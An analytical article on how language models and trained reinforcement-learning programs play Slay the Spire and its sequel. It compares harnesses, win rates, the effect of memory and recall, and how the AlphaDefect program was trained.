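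The prompt also includes a short record of the current run's deck-building choices. On floor 43 of one run, the record showed that the deck was built around Shivs, small knives that take no energy to play. The changing part of the prompt stays at around 5,000 tokens however long the run lasts.

The harness also makes some of the game decisions. A typical run has 67 calls to the main model, and one call can plan a whole turn. Fixed rules or a smaller, faster model handle roughly 500 other decisions, including some choices about targets and the map. A win with AgenticSTS therefore depends to an unusual degree on the harness as well as the main model.

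Cheng and colleagues tested which stores matter by having Gemini 3.1 Pro play 50 games at base difficulty, ten under each of five conditions. The model always played the Silent, a character who relies on poison and cards that use little energy. Scoring is similar to Orak's, with 100 for a win.

| What the prompt contained | Wins in 10 games | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced instructions, no past fights or skills | 3 | 70.4 |
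| Full instructions, no past fights or skills | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full instructions and skills written by people | 6 | 85.5 |
| Full instructions and skills filled in from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Full instructions, skills written by people and past fights | 6 | 82.1 |

The skills may help, but ten games per condition are too few to tell. In the cleanest comparison, full instructions with and without skills, the results differ by two games. Even a gap as wide as 3 wins versus 6 would appear about 37% of the time if the conditions were equally good. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise in win rate from 30% to 60% would require roughly 42 games per condition. The past fights made no visible difference.

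Cheng and colleagues also let the agent climb the Ascension levels, moving up after each win and retrying after each loss. When it could update its records of past fights and skills between runs, it got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8. Without updates, it stopped at levels 2 to 4. The number of games also varied, and an agent with more attempts tends to climb higher whatever it remembers, so this evidence that memory helps is weaker than it looks.

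Changing the model affected scores more than changing the stores of past fights and skills. With reduced instructions and no past fights or skills, mean scores were 70.4 for Gemini, 41.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 14.6 for the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B. When Cheng and colleagues added past fights and skills from Gemini's games, Qwen's score rose to 26.9 but DeepSeek's fell to 33.8. Neither model won any of its five games under either condition. The samples are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that a harness helps every model equally, since advice that suits one model may distract another.

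The biggest gap came from replacing the whole harness. Cheng and colleagues ran two publicly available agents, STS2MCP and CharTyr, with the same Gemini model, character and difficulty. Each agent lost all five of its games. STS2MCP lost on floor 18 on average and CharTyr on floor 6, while AgenticSTS without past fights or skills reached floor 39. Both publicly available agents keep a growing transcript, and in the longest STS2MCP run a single prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens.

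The transcript may not be the only cause, because the agents differ in other ways too. CharTyr often sent commands that the game rejected. AgenticSTS sets how long the model thinks and can plan a turn in one call, while the other two use the default thinking setting and call the model for every action. Still, the result shows that a model that wins more than half its games with one harness can look unable to get past the first act with another.

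### GPT-6 Astra playing through text

AgenticSTS used an older model than those at the top of SpireClimb. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* includes a test of GPT-6 Astra itself, on the sequel at Ascension 10. The model's only memory was its short notes, and it had no wiki and no way to try out moves in advance.

Astra lost all 11 games it played. The researchers had planned 25, five with each character, but a game typically took over two hours, and because of the cost they adopted a rule to end the test after ten straight losses. Astra still reached the final bosses in five games. On average it got to floor 34.5, slightly further than the researchers' own trained program on the same seeds, though that program won one game.

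Eleven losses in a row are consistent with a true win rate as high as 24%. A player who wins 20% of runs would lose 11 in a row about one time in twelve.

Other models did no better through the same interface. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost all 12 games it completed, on average at floor 12. GPT-6.1 Terra, at a slightly lower reasoning setting, lost all five, though it reached floor 42 in one.

Because the interface was text, none of these losses could have come from a missed click or a misread picture. The interface sometimes showed a file path instead of an energy symbol, but the games show that Ascension 10 is hard for Astra even when it doesn't have to operate a screen. Its mistakes must have come mainly from its decisions or from information missing from its short notes.

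The researchers also had Astra play the Defect from the screen through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with mouse control, the game's wiki and open internet access. It lost all eight games. The researchers did not record the seeds, and Codex had deleted the screenshots from its history, so they call this an unverified observation and leave it out of their statistics. Astra won no games through either interface, so the two tests can't show which interface suits it better.

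### What happens when a model loses its reasoning

The clearest measurement of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the history when it gets long.

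The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so part of the gap could in principle have another cause. At the same setting, the gap is just as striking:

| Reasoning setting | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored above 96% at every reasoning setting, even with extra reasoning switched off. With notes alone, its score depended heavily on the setting, probably because the model had to keep working out things it had already understood, and more thinking time helped it do so. Preserving the reasoning was also cheaper. At the maximum setting, the test cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 with notes alone.

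This kind of forgetting probably matters less in Slay the Spire. A player of an ARC puzzle has to discover the rules and then remember them, whereas here the rules are printed on the cards and the screen shows most of the current position. But a model can still lose its plan. Suppose it works out that playing Bash and then Strike sets up a kill next turn. If the harness keeps only the note "played Bash", the model has to redo the calculation before its next card and may reach a different answer.

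The text interface in which Astra lost 11 games resembles ARC Prize's standard harness in that the model had access to its earlier reasoning only through short notes. Astra might do better on the sequel with its reasoning preserved, but we can't estimate by how much from the ARC result, because a gain of 36 percentage points on puzzles doesn't convert to a set number of extra wins.

### Which comparisons with SpireClimb are fair

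The main results differ in several ways at once:

| Test | Game and difficulty | Model | Interface | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Orak* | Original, base | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | Beat the second boss in 2 of 3 runs |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sequel, base | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text, with skills | 6 wins in 10 |
| *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* | Sequel, Ascension 10 | GPT-6 Astra | Text, with short notes | 0 wins in 11 |
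| SpireClimb | Original, base | GPT-6 Astra | Screen | 98% |
| SpireClimb | Original, Ascension 20 | GPT-6 Astra | Screen | 17% |

Comparisons within SpireClimb are the safest. If Epoch used one harness throughout, Astra's fall from 98% to 17% comes from the difficulty setting, not the software. Comparing two models is also reasonable, though the same harness may suit one better. That matters little when one model wins 17% of its runs and another wins almost none, but it could easily matter for the three-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra.

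Astra's 17% win rate and its 0 wins in 11 don't show that models play better from the screen, because the results come from different games and a player with a 17% win rate would lose 11 runs in a row about one time in eight. SpireClimb's runs of the sequel at Ascension 10 are a much closer match for the text-based test, since the model, game and difficulty are the same. However, SpireClimb lets models consult the game's wiki, according to *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, and the text interface did not. A gap between those two results could therefore come from the wiki, the memory, the game version or the small number of text games, as well as from the screen.

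Orak's scores can't be converted into win rates, because fixed rules determined many of the decisions and the runs may have stopped early.

The AgenticSTS win rates are also well below Astra's 98%, but they affect how to read the rise on SpireClimb. Cheng and colleagues ran those 50 games before the end of May 2026. Epoch says that around that time, leading models could barely win the original game at base difficulty. On the sequel, Gemini 3.1 Pro was winning 6 games in 10 with text and skills, and 3 in 10 with neither skills nor past fights. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two games may not be equally hard at their easiest settings. But it makes it likely that some models in the spring of 2026 could already play better than a test through the screen would have shown, and that part of the rise since then comes from better handling of the screen and better tracking of a long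 run, rather than better card choices.

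## Why models lose at the hardest setting

The best evidence on how language models lose comes from *SpireBench* (2026), a separate benchmark by Scott Lowe and Sander Keemink. They had 20 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, play the full original game at Ascension 20. According to Chen and colleagues, the strongest models played about as well as an average person and much worse than experts. Fujiwara, writing for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, reports that the models had the most trouble in the second half of a run and died because they put safety first too often.

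Playing cautiously can lose a game of Slay the Spire. The game ends when hit points run out, but hit points saved in the first act are worth little if the deck can't kill the last boss.

### How playing safe weakens a deck

A cautious player avoids elites, rests instead of upgrading cards, and picks cards that help in the next fight. These choices save hit points in the short term but leave the player weaker much later in the run. For example, a player who avoids one elite per act ends the third act with three fewer relics.

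At Ascension 20, the Ironclad has at most 75 hit points, and resting at a rest site late in the second act restores 22 of them. He could instead use the site to upgrade Demon Form, which would then raise the damage of each attack by 3 every turn instead of 2. Against the boss with 450 hit points from the earlier example, playing three Strikes a turn, he would win in 9 turns instead of 11. If he loses 15 hit points in a typical turn after blocking, the upgrade saves him 30 hit points in that fight, and more in later boss fights. Resting still looks better because he gets the 22 hit points immediately, while the boss is many floors away.

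Resting is right if the player would otherwise die in the next fight, but it is a mistake to keep playing cautiously with hit points to spare.

This habit hurts models more at the hardest setting than at base difficulty. Chen and colleagues say SpireClimb's win rate at Ascension 20 counts only runs that kill the Heart, which has 800 hit points at that level. A player using three plain Strikes a turn would need 45 turns to kill it. One of the three keys to the Heart comes from an elite, so a route that avoids every elite cannot win.

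An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a program can learn to survive longer without winning. Partway through training their Ironclad program for the sequel, they hid the identities of cards, relics and enemies from it. With further training, it survived longer and reached the third act in 31% of 1,000 test runs, but it won none of them.

### When avoiding a fight is sensible

Whether a model should fight more elites depends on how well it fights. Suppose a model that wins 17% of its runs fights three extra elites. If each fight carries a 5% risk of death, the model survives all three 86% of the time. The extra relics are worth the risk if they raise its chance of winning the rest of the run from 17% to at least 20%. If each fight carries a 20% risk, the model survives all three only 51% of the time, and the relics would have to nearly double that chance, to 33%.

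A cautious route may be reasonable for a model that fights poorly, and telling it to be bolder could make it lose sooner.

*Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* offers some support for this from game-specific programs. Its "zero-search" programs choose each move without simulating what might follow. The researchers paired them with Spire Mentor, a program that simulates thousands of continuations before each move in a fight. One program made the choices outside fights, such as routes, cards and purchases, and the other played the fights. Each pairing played the same 400 seeds of the sequel at Ascension 10 with the Ironclad and the Regent, another character:

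| Choices outside fights | Play in fights | Ironclad wins | Regent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spire Mentor | Spire Mentor | 67 | 18 |
| Zero-search | Spire Mentor | 52 | 70 |
| Spire Mentor | Zero-search | 22 | 2 |
| Zero-search | Zero-search | 41 | 55 |

With the Ironclad, Spire Mentor's choices worked better than the zero-search program's when Spire Mentor also played the fights, but much worse when it didn't. How good a deck is can depend on who plays it. An expert's risky route might likewise fail for a language model that can't play the fights as the expert would.

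### Why early mistakes are hard to see

In an early version of the same researchers' Ironclad program, the third act's boss fight accounted for 7% of decisions and 59% of losses at base difficulty. That is about 19 times as many losses per decision as in the rest of the run.

A run that ends at a boss may have been lost much earlier. If the deck deals too little damage, the program can play every move against the boss correctly and still lose. The mistake may have been skipping an elite fight 30 floors earlier. The program may then have won several fights in good health, with no sign that skipping the elite had been a mistake.

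To find out when runs went wrong, the researchers took 125 losses to the final bosses at Ascension 10 and had the program replay the whole third act 12 times for each loss. In 90 of the 125 cases, or 72%, it lost all 12 replays. They conclude that the decisive errors usually came in the first two acts. This is a little too strong, since a position with a 10% chance of winning would still produce 12 losses in a row 28% of the time. But the results do suggest that most of these runs were already unlikely to win when the third act began.

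Extra practice on the second final boss didn't fix the problem. In 1,024 games, the Ironclad won 141, about the same as the 138 it won after ordinary further training, while the Regent won 102 instead of 138. Letting Spire Mentor take over for both final bosses helped modestly. From 251 Ironclad positions, it won 66 runs, compared with 51 for the zero-search program.

The training method chose which parts of the game to practise by assigning 65% of the blame for a lost fight to the fight itself and 35% to the start of the same act. A loss to the last boss therefore added no practice in the first two acts, although the replays suggest that most such losses began there.

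A language model that reviews its own defeats could make the same error. After dying to the last boss, it may note that it should have blocked more on the final turn. That advice might be correct but not help in the next run, and it could make that run worse if the model responds by picking even more defensive cards.

### Is the deck really at fault?

Chen and colleagues got a rather different result with their own, much stronger program. They took the 241 lost boss positions that the program had replayed with the Defect and gave them to a solver that knew every coming random outcome. The solver won both fights from 191 of them, or 79%, so most of those decks were good enough to win, at least with that knowledge. Searching ahead without seeing the outcomes raised the share of positions from which the program itself won both fights only from 41% to 46%.

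Five changes meant to improve the program's deck building, including extra rewards for a valuable deck and more training on choices outside fights, did not raise its win rate. Pushing the program toward particular types of deck lowered the rate by 6 to 12 percentage points.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The zero-search Ironclad won about 13% of its runs in the replay study, while Chen and colleagues' Defect won 77%. A weak player probably builds many decks that can't win. Once a player builds good decks, its remaining losses depend more on the draw and on exact play. Language models win at most 20% of runs at Ascension 20, which is closer to the weaker program's rate, so their decks are probably often at fault too. This is only an analogy, because the two programs played the sequel and learned it in a very different way from language models.

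Losing late is also weak evidence of caution by itself, because any player good enough to survive the first two acts but not good enough to win will die in the third. In the replay study, 37% of runs ended before the first of the two final bosses, 23% at that boss and 27% at the second. When GPT-6 Astra played the sequel through text, it also lost six of its 11 games before the final bosses.

### Other explanations

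Epoch's win rates don't show whether models lose because of bad strategy, wrong calculations in fights, or mistakes on the screen, but other results help narrow down the causes.

**Mistakes in using the screen** are unlikely to be the main cause. Astra wins almost every run at base difficulty using the same kinds of screen, and it also lost every game of the sequel that it played in text, without a mouse.

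**Weak arithmetic** is a more serious alternative to caution as an explanation, because it also produces late losses. Chen and colleagues' programs are normally given the results of some calculations, such as each card's damage after all modifiers and the hit points the player would lose by ending the turn. When the researchers removed these from the Ironclad program partway through training, it lost almost every run at first. After more training, it won 49% of runs, compared with 57% for a version that had kept them. Both versions reached the third act about equally often (82% and 85%), so most of the difference in wins arose in that act. Small calculation errors can apparently do little harm in the first two acts and then lose the run in the third.

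A language model can do these sums in its reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if a model does well for two acts and fails in the third, either poor arithmetic or poor strategy could explain it.

**Lost context** could look like either. A model that forgets its plan for the deck may start taking whatever card looks best on its own. This would also lead to late losses, since the deck depends on many choices fitting together. No experiment has measured how much this hurts performance at Ascension 20.

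**Bad luck** decides many single runs, but it can't explain why models lose at least four in five. 8e9f's program won nine in ten Ironclad runs at the hardest setting without knowing the seeds. Chen and colleagues compared 15 versions of their Defect program, saved at different points late in training, on the same 1,000 seeds of the sequel. On 783 seeds, some versions won and others lost. All 15 lost on at most 217 seeds, so a player of about the same strength could have avoided most losses.

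Those versions typically diverged in one of the first fights of a run, when they chose differently between two moves that the program rated almost equally. The difference then grew over the rest of the run. Some losses may therefore not come from any mistake that a reviewer could find.

**Playing the same way at every difficulty** may explain much of why models lose. The zero-search researchers took 139,744 decisions from their Ironclad program's runs at Ascension 10 and changed the difficulty setting in its input to base difficulty. The program's preferred move changed in only 5.9% of these decisions, and in 15% of those made in shops. Its estimated chance of winning rose from 16% to 80%, which suggests it had learned that Ascension 10 was much harder but hadn't learned to play it very differently.

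The caution that Fujiwara describes would fit SpireClimb's scores well if language models play similarly. At base difficulty, a careful player can beat the last boss with an ordinary deck. The same habits would fail at Ascension 20 because they produce about the same deck for much harder fights. Nobody seems to have tested this on a language model, although it would be easy to show a model the same position at two Ascension levels and compare its choices.

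### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change would help:

| Explanation | What testers could change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much caution | Make the model fight one more elite per act when it has plenty of hit points | More early deaths but more wins overall |
| Weak arithmetic | Show the damage and remaining hit points for each possible play | More wins, mainly from runs that reach the third act |
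| Lost context | Preserve the model's reasoning throughout the run | More wins, and fewer abandoned plans |
| Screen mistakes | Have the model play the same seeds through text | More wins with the same instructions and memory |
| Bad luck | Replay lost boss fights with new random outcomes | Wins from many of the lost positions |

The test of caution is the hardest to interpret. If the model wins less often with the extra elites, it may have been right to avoid them, or it may have lacked the skill to use the rewards. Testers could partly avoid this problem by starting the model at the beginning of the third act with decks that experts had built on the same seeds. If it won far more often with those decks than with its own, its choices in the first two acts would probably explain its usual losses. If it still lost, the result would be less clear, because the pairings with Spire Mentor show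 that one program can do badly with a deck that works well for another.

Records of ordinary runs would also help distinguish excessive caution from bad calculation, and examining them takes less work than running new experiments. An overly cautious model should reach the third act with more hit points than winning players have, but with fewer relics and upgraded cards. A model that calculates badly should arrive with fewer hit points than expected for its deck and route.

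## The sequel as a check on prior knowledge

The original *Slay the Spire* had been on sale for almost nine years when Epoch AI released SpireClimb. Players had written wikis, card rankings and strategy guides and posted many recorded runs, and much of the writing is probably in the training data of large language models. A model that wins 98% of its runs may be following advice from good players.

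This objection applies even if a model hasn't memorised any run, because general knowledge of the game is enough. The Awakened One, one of the original game's three possible third-act bosses, hits harder each time the player plays a power card. The map shows which boss the player will face but not what it does. A player who already knows can stop collecting power cards like Demon Form many floors before the fight, while a newcomer finds out during the fight, after building the wrong deck.

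Models seem to know the original Slay the Spire well. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, found in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could write a mostly playable but somewhat broken text version of it. This is weak evidence of recall, because the agent apparently had internet access. For its board-game benchmark, Epoch AI preferred a somewhat obscure game so that models would not know it from training, whereas Slay the Spire is very well known.

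Recall alone probably doesn't explain the six-month rise in scores, though. The same guides were available when leading models could barely win at base difficulty. Newer models may remember more of what they read, but their memory is unlikely to have improved that much.

### What Astra scored on the sequel

To check whether models were relying on prior knowledge of the original game, Epoch also had them play *Slay the Spire 2*. The sequel came out only in March 2026, so the models had far less text about it to learn from. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs at Ascension 10, the hardest standard setting. They conclude that the top models' scores on the original "didn't come solely from prior knowledge".

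Chen and colleagues, citing the full report by Ou and Chen, say that the sequel was at version 0.107.1 and that the best result was 35%. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore did no better than Astra on the sequel, although it scored three points higher than Astra on the original game at Ascension 20. Neither summary gives an exact sequel score for any other model, or any score at the sequel's base difficulty.

They also omit the number of runs, but a figure in another paper suggests a minimum. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* describes its own test of Astra, designed to decide between win rates of 10% and 34.7%. The higher figure is presumably Epoch's score before rounding. If so, Epoch ran Astra at least 49 times, because no smaller number of runs can give 34.7%. Seventeen wins in 49 runs would fit, with a 95% interval of 23% to 49%. So would 26 wins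 in 75 runs, with an interval of 25% to 46%, and 75 runs would be 15 with each of the five characters then in the game.

Astra lost 11 games in a row in that text-based test, at its maximum reasoning setting and apparently on the same version of the game. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's result, because a model with a true win rate of 34.7% would lose 11 in a row less than 1% of the time.

The text interface lacked SpireClimb's access to the game's wiki, so Astra may need to look things up to win at the sequel. But Astra also lost all eight games in the researchers' unverified trial with the Defect, where it did have the wiki. At the 35% win rate Epoch measured, that would happen about one time in 30. The wiki alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but a better form of memory in Epoch's harness might. For now, the 35% is best read as Astra's win rate with Epoch's harness.

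### Why 35% is not better than 17%

Astra's win rate on the sequel is about twice its 17% on the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier. Mantell and Stewart's estimates for top human players provide a rough yardstick:

| | Original, Ascension 20 | Sequel, Ascension 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top human players win | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra wins | 17% | 35% |
| Astra's win rate as a share of theirs | 20% | 37% |
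| Their odds of winning compared with Astra's | 28 times | 35 times |
| Astra's risk of dying in each fight compared with theirs | 10 times | 20 times |

The odds are wins divided by losses, so 95% means 19 wins for every loss. Like the earlier illustration, the last row assumes that a run has 15 equally dangerous fights.

Astra looks closer to the best players in the sequel than in the first game when measured by win rate, but further from them when measured by odds or risk per fight. The human estimates are too rough to settle which is right. If top players won 90% of runs in the sequel instead of 95%, Astra would be closer to them in the sequel on all three measures. In their summary of Epoch's report, Chen and colleagues state only that top players win at least 80% of runs at the hardest setting of both games.

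A cleaner comparison would have the same people play both games under the same rule on reloading fights, with enough runs to measure each win rate to within a few percentage points. Testers could then find an Ascension level in each game at which those people win equally often, and run the models at those levels. This would also account for the need to kill the Heart to win at Ascension 20 on SpireClimb, which the sequel's runs don't include.

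The choice of human players would also matter, because they bring their own prior knowledge. Someone with thousands of hours in the original starts the sequel with a good sense of when to skip a card. The most informative group would be strong players of the original who had never tried the sequel. If Astra's results dropped much more than theirs from the original to the sequel, at equally hard settings, that would suggest Astra had relied more on remembered details.

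### How new the sequel was to the models

Models tested in October may still have learned about the sequel in training, depending on when each model's training data ended. Mantell and Stewart don't give those dates and say only that models know less about the sequel.

Plenty of material about the sequel was soon available to learn from. Mega Crit sold 3 million copies in the first week. Cheng and colleagues cite a public database of the sequel's contents that was online by May. In September, つきひ (2026) encouraged readers of the Japanese games site 4Gamer to beat Ascension 10 with every character, in the strategy article *「Slay the Spire 2」のアセンション10は，最高難度に近いらしい。なら，全キャラA10クリアしようぜ！* By 13 November, players had uploaded almost 2.8 million runs to the site Spire Codex, including the cards they gained and lost on each floor.

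Much of the advice for the original game still applies, too. Energy, block and enemy intents work as before, and three of the five characters in version 0.107.1 (the Ironclad, the Silent and the Defect) come from the original. The other two, the Necrobinder and the Regent, are new.

If Epoch divided its runs equally among the five characters, Astra could have scored 35% by winning 58% of runs with the returning characters and none with the new ones. That extreme split is unlikely, but win rates for each character would show how far the actual results were from it.

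Even a run with the Ironclad includes much that guides to the original don't cover, such as new bosses. Updates also make some advice about the sequel out of date. Mega Crit reworked several cards within weeks of release, then partly reversed the changes after players protested. Serin (2026) reports in *Slay the Spire 2 update fixes RNG* that a June update repaired the game's random number generation after a player investigated it for eight hours and found a fault. Such a repair changes the odds of some events, but most strategy advice still applies.

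Knowledge of the game seems to have remained mostly useful after later updates. Chen and colleagues trained their Defect program on versions up to 0.111.0 and tested it on 0.113.1, which had about 12% more cards, enemies and other content. After they updated its content list, without further training, it won 76.9% of runs, compared with 76.7% before. Most of what it had learned about playing the Defect evidently still worked. A guide that a language model was trained on in the summer may likewise still be useful to it.

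When the researchers had their program for the Fool, a character added in November, play the Necrobinder unchanged, it lost all 192 runs and reached floor 17 on average. Language models should adapt better than the program did, because they can read what an unfamiliar card does. Still, this result is a reason to treat the new characters as the harder test of playing without recalled knowledge.

A tester could check what a model remembers by naming 100 cards from each game, asking for the cost and effect of each without internet access, and marking the answers against the game's files. If Astra got 95 right for the original and 20 for the sequel, its 35% would be strong evidence of skill without recall. If it got 90 right for the sequel, the sequel would hardly be a check on prior knowledge. Mantell and Stewart don't mention such a quiz.

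### Claude in the release week

*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes a small experiment from March 2026 that shows how models played the sequel when it was too new to be in their training data. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Claude Opus 4.6, played through text on a Friday night stream with a budget of $100 in credit. A mod sent them the full state of the game, and they could keep notes within and across runs.

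The models played four games as the Necrobinder and never beat the first act's boss. The Necrobinder fights alongside Osty, a skeletal companion who absorbs damage that gets past her block. One of her starting cards deals extra damage equal to Osty's hit points, so strengthening Osty helps with both attack and defence. The models received a description of this every turn but never built their play around it. Doom, a status that kills weakened enemies, takes effect at the end of the enemy's turn, after the enemy has attacked. The models were unsure of this timing and sometimes played as if doom would prevent the attack. They never recorded this confusion in their notes or tried to resolve it.

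Opus then played the Ironclad and did better, getting through the first act and deep into the second. There it met a sandworm, a boss that isn't in the original game. The sandworm starts a countdown from 4 and adds cards called Frantic Escape to the deck, each of which delays the countdown by a turn. The game only hints at what happens at zero. Opus reasoned, "To be safe, I will not play Frantic Escape", and decided to watch, and the sandworm killed it when the countdown reached zero.

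Recall also hurt the models' play somewhat. Both models kept refusing new cards to keep the deck small, which is sound for a strong deck late in a run but terrible when the deck is ten weak starting cards. The author thinks they had picked up the principle in training without learning when it applies.

The author attributes the gap between the characters to Claude playing well when a situation resembles its training data and badly when it doesn't. The trial is consistent with that explanation but can't establish it, because it included only four games with one character and an unstated, probably smaller number with another. The conditions also differed. Sonnet played some of the Necrobinder games but none of the Ironclad ones, and Opus had notes from earlier runs by the time it tried the Ironclad.

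The Necrobinder may also be harder for a machine to play. The zero-search programs learned the sequel from scratch, with no knowledge of the original, and at Ascension 10 they won 15.6% of runs with the Ironclad and 1.6% with the Necrobinder. A gap in the same direction appears even when the programs start out knowing neither character.

The trial can show that the models of the time often failed to use rules they were given in writing, but it is much weaker evidence about Astra. On ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize describes it as turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. A model that can do that should be able to figure out how Osty works, though the ARC-AGI-3 games involve no deck building.

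### How much recall may still help

Recall of the original alone is very unlikely to explain the scores. Astra won about a third of its runs against the sequel's new enemies at Ascension 10. If it could only repeat advice about particular cards and bosses in the original, it should have lost nearly every run, as most tested models do at the original's hardest setting.

The 35% is compatible with recall adding only two percentage points to Astra's win rate on the original game, or with recall accounting for most of its wins at Ascension 20. Wiki access makes the effect of recall even harder to estimate, because a model can look up a boss that wasn't in its training data. Recalling individual facts is therefore less valuable in both games, but a wiki page is a poor substitute for the ability to judge whether a deck is good enough.

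A packaging fault in Chen and colleagues' program for the Regent gives some indication of how much learned knowledge of cards can matter. The fault erased what the program had learned about individual cards and relics but left the rest intact. The program won 11 of 28 runs (39%) with the fault, compared with 117 of 151 (77%) after the repair. The fault roughly halved the win rate, though the runs used different seeds and the sample is small. A language model without prior knowledge of the cards could still read their text, so its win rate would probably fall less.

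Testers could measure the effect of prior knowledge on language models more directly with a mod that gives every card, relic and enemy in the original game a new name and picture but leaves the rules alone. A model would then have to judge a card such as Demon Form by its text, without relying on what players say about it. Comparing win rates on the same seeds with and without the mod would give a fair estimate of how much recall of names and reputations helps, although a model might still recognise some famous cards from their effects. A stricter version would also change the numbers and how the bosses behave, so that remembered advice would sometimes be wrong.

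An easier test, which needs no mod, would be to have Astra play the Fool. Mega Crit added this character in November 2026, after Epoch had tested Astra, so Astra's training data can't have included a guide to playing it. Testers would have to switch off the wiki and adjust for differences in difficulty between characters. If Astra then did about as well with the Fool as with the Ironclad, remembering character-specific strategy would matter little.

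## Human players and programs trained for the game

GPT-6 Astra's 35% win rate on the sequel is about twice that of the runs ordinary players upload, and well under half that of the best players. Win rates vary far more among programs trained only for Slay the Spire. At the sequel's hardest setting they range from 8% to 80%, and one program wins 90% of its runs on the original.

### How often people win

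Mantell and Stewart estimate that top human players win about 85% of runs at the original game's hardest setting and about 95% at the sequel's. They give no sample or method for these estimates, so it is unclear who counts as a top player, which characters these players use, and whether they ever reload a fight.

Win rates like these tend to be a little too high, because people identify the top players by their results. Suppose 50 players all had a true win rate of 80% and played 20 runs each. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them would win 19 or more, and that player would seem to have a win rate of at least 95%. The effect is smaller if each player has hundreds of runs on record, as some of the best may.

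The best source on ordinary players is Spire Codex, a site where people upload their runs of the sequel. Chen and colleagues collected its figures for single-player runs at Ascension 10. Win rates ranged from 10.9% with the Ironclad to 19.9% with the Silent, in samples of 707 to 27,025 runs.

These players are probably better than the average owner of the game. They care enough to upload their runs, and the game unlocks each Ascension level only after a win at the level below. Some may also have reloaded fights to replay them. Players won 16.4% of their Necrobinder runs on version 0.111.0 and 11.5% on version 0.113.1. The update may have made the game harder, or a different group of people may have played it first.

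An average over runs is also a poor guide to any one player's win rate. If one run in ten came from someone who wins 80% of the time and the rest came from people who win 9%, the average would be 16%, though nobody in the sample wins at that rate. Strong players do use the site, but they are rare. Among players with at least 20 uploaded runs with the same character on version 0.111.0, Chen and colleagues found that only 0.9% won at least 80% of their runs with the Necrobinder, and 5.1% with the Silent. A few of those were probably lucky, since a player with a true win rate of 70% has about a one in four chance of winning at least 16 of 20 runs.

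Astra therefore plays the sequel better than the typical uploader and much worse than the best players. The comparison is rough, because Epoch tested Astra on an older version and let it consult the game's wiki. Chen and colleagues give no comparable win rate for ordinary players of the original game. In the SpireBench tests, the strongest language models played that game about as well as the average person, but GPT-6.1 Sol's 20% is far below the 85% of top players.

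### How AlphaDefect chooses a move

AlphaDefect, which Chen and colleagues published on 1 December 2026, plays the sequel with a separate neural network for each of six characters. Each network makes every decision in its character's runs, from choosing the route to playing cards in fights.

The network receives the game as a list of records instead of a picture, with one record for each enemy, relic, potion, card in hand and so on. Each record contains an identity, fixed facts from the game's files such as a card's cost and type, and current values such as hit points. The network learns its own numerical description of every card and enemy during training. It receives the contents of the draw pile but not their order. For each enemy, it receives the current intent and only the odds of later moves.

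The software that runs the game also does some arithmetic for the network that a person could do from the screen. For example, suppose that in the original game's Jaw Worm fight, the Ironclad has 80 hit points and 1 energy left after playing Bash, and his hand holds one Strike and one Defend. The software reports that the Strike will now deal 9 damage and that he will lose 11 hit points if he ends the turn. It also reports that he will finish the turn with 69 hit points if he plays the Strike and 74 if he plays the Defend.

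The network then gives each legal move a score, s. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of move i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all legal moves j)

If the Strike scored 2, the Defend 1 and ending the turn 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. During training, the program picks moves at random with these probabilities, so it sometimes tries lower-scoring ones. In tests, it plays the move with the highest score.

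### How AlphaDefect learned

Chen and colleagues ran a few hundred copies of the game at once, without graphics, and collected 5,000 to 10,000 decisions a second. They used one or two ordinary gaming graphics cards. The networks learned from 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions per character, with the largest figure including decisions made while developing the method. At about 800 decisions a run, 6.7 billion equals more than 8 million full runs.

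In a full run, the program earns 0.02 points of reward per floor, usually 0.1 for beating the first act's boss, 0.5 for the second act's boss, 1.5 for the first of the two final bosses and 4 for winning the run. A win is worth about 7 points in total. Full runs give no reward for collecting relics or staying healthy, so the program has to learn when those things help. It also plays separate practice fights, which reward it for winning and usually for keeping its hit points.

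Along with its move scores, the network estimates how much reward the rest of the run will bring. Training compares that estimate with what happened. If V is the estimate and r the reward received, the surprise at one step is

surprise = r + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the program beats the first final boss 90% of the time and, when it does, beats the second 80% of the time. Ignoring the small reward per floor, its estimate before the first boss should be 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 4 = 4.23. If it wins that fight, it receives 1.5 and its new estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the surprise is 1.5 + 3.2 − 4.23 = +0.47. If it dies, the surprise is −4.23, which changes the network much more than the win would.

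The learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes moves that led to better results than predicted more likely and the others less likely. It changes these probabilities in small steps. For example, if a move had a 30% probability when the program played it, PPO stops raising that probability at 36% until the program has played new games.

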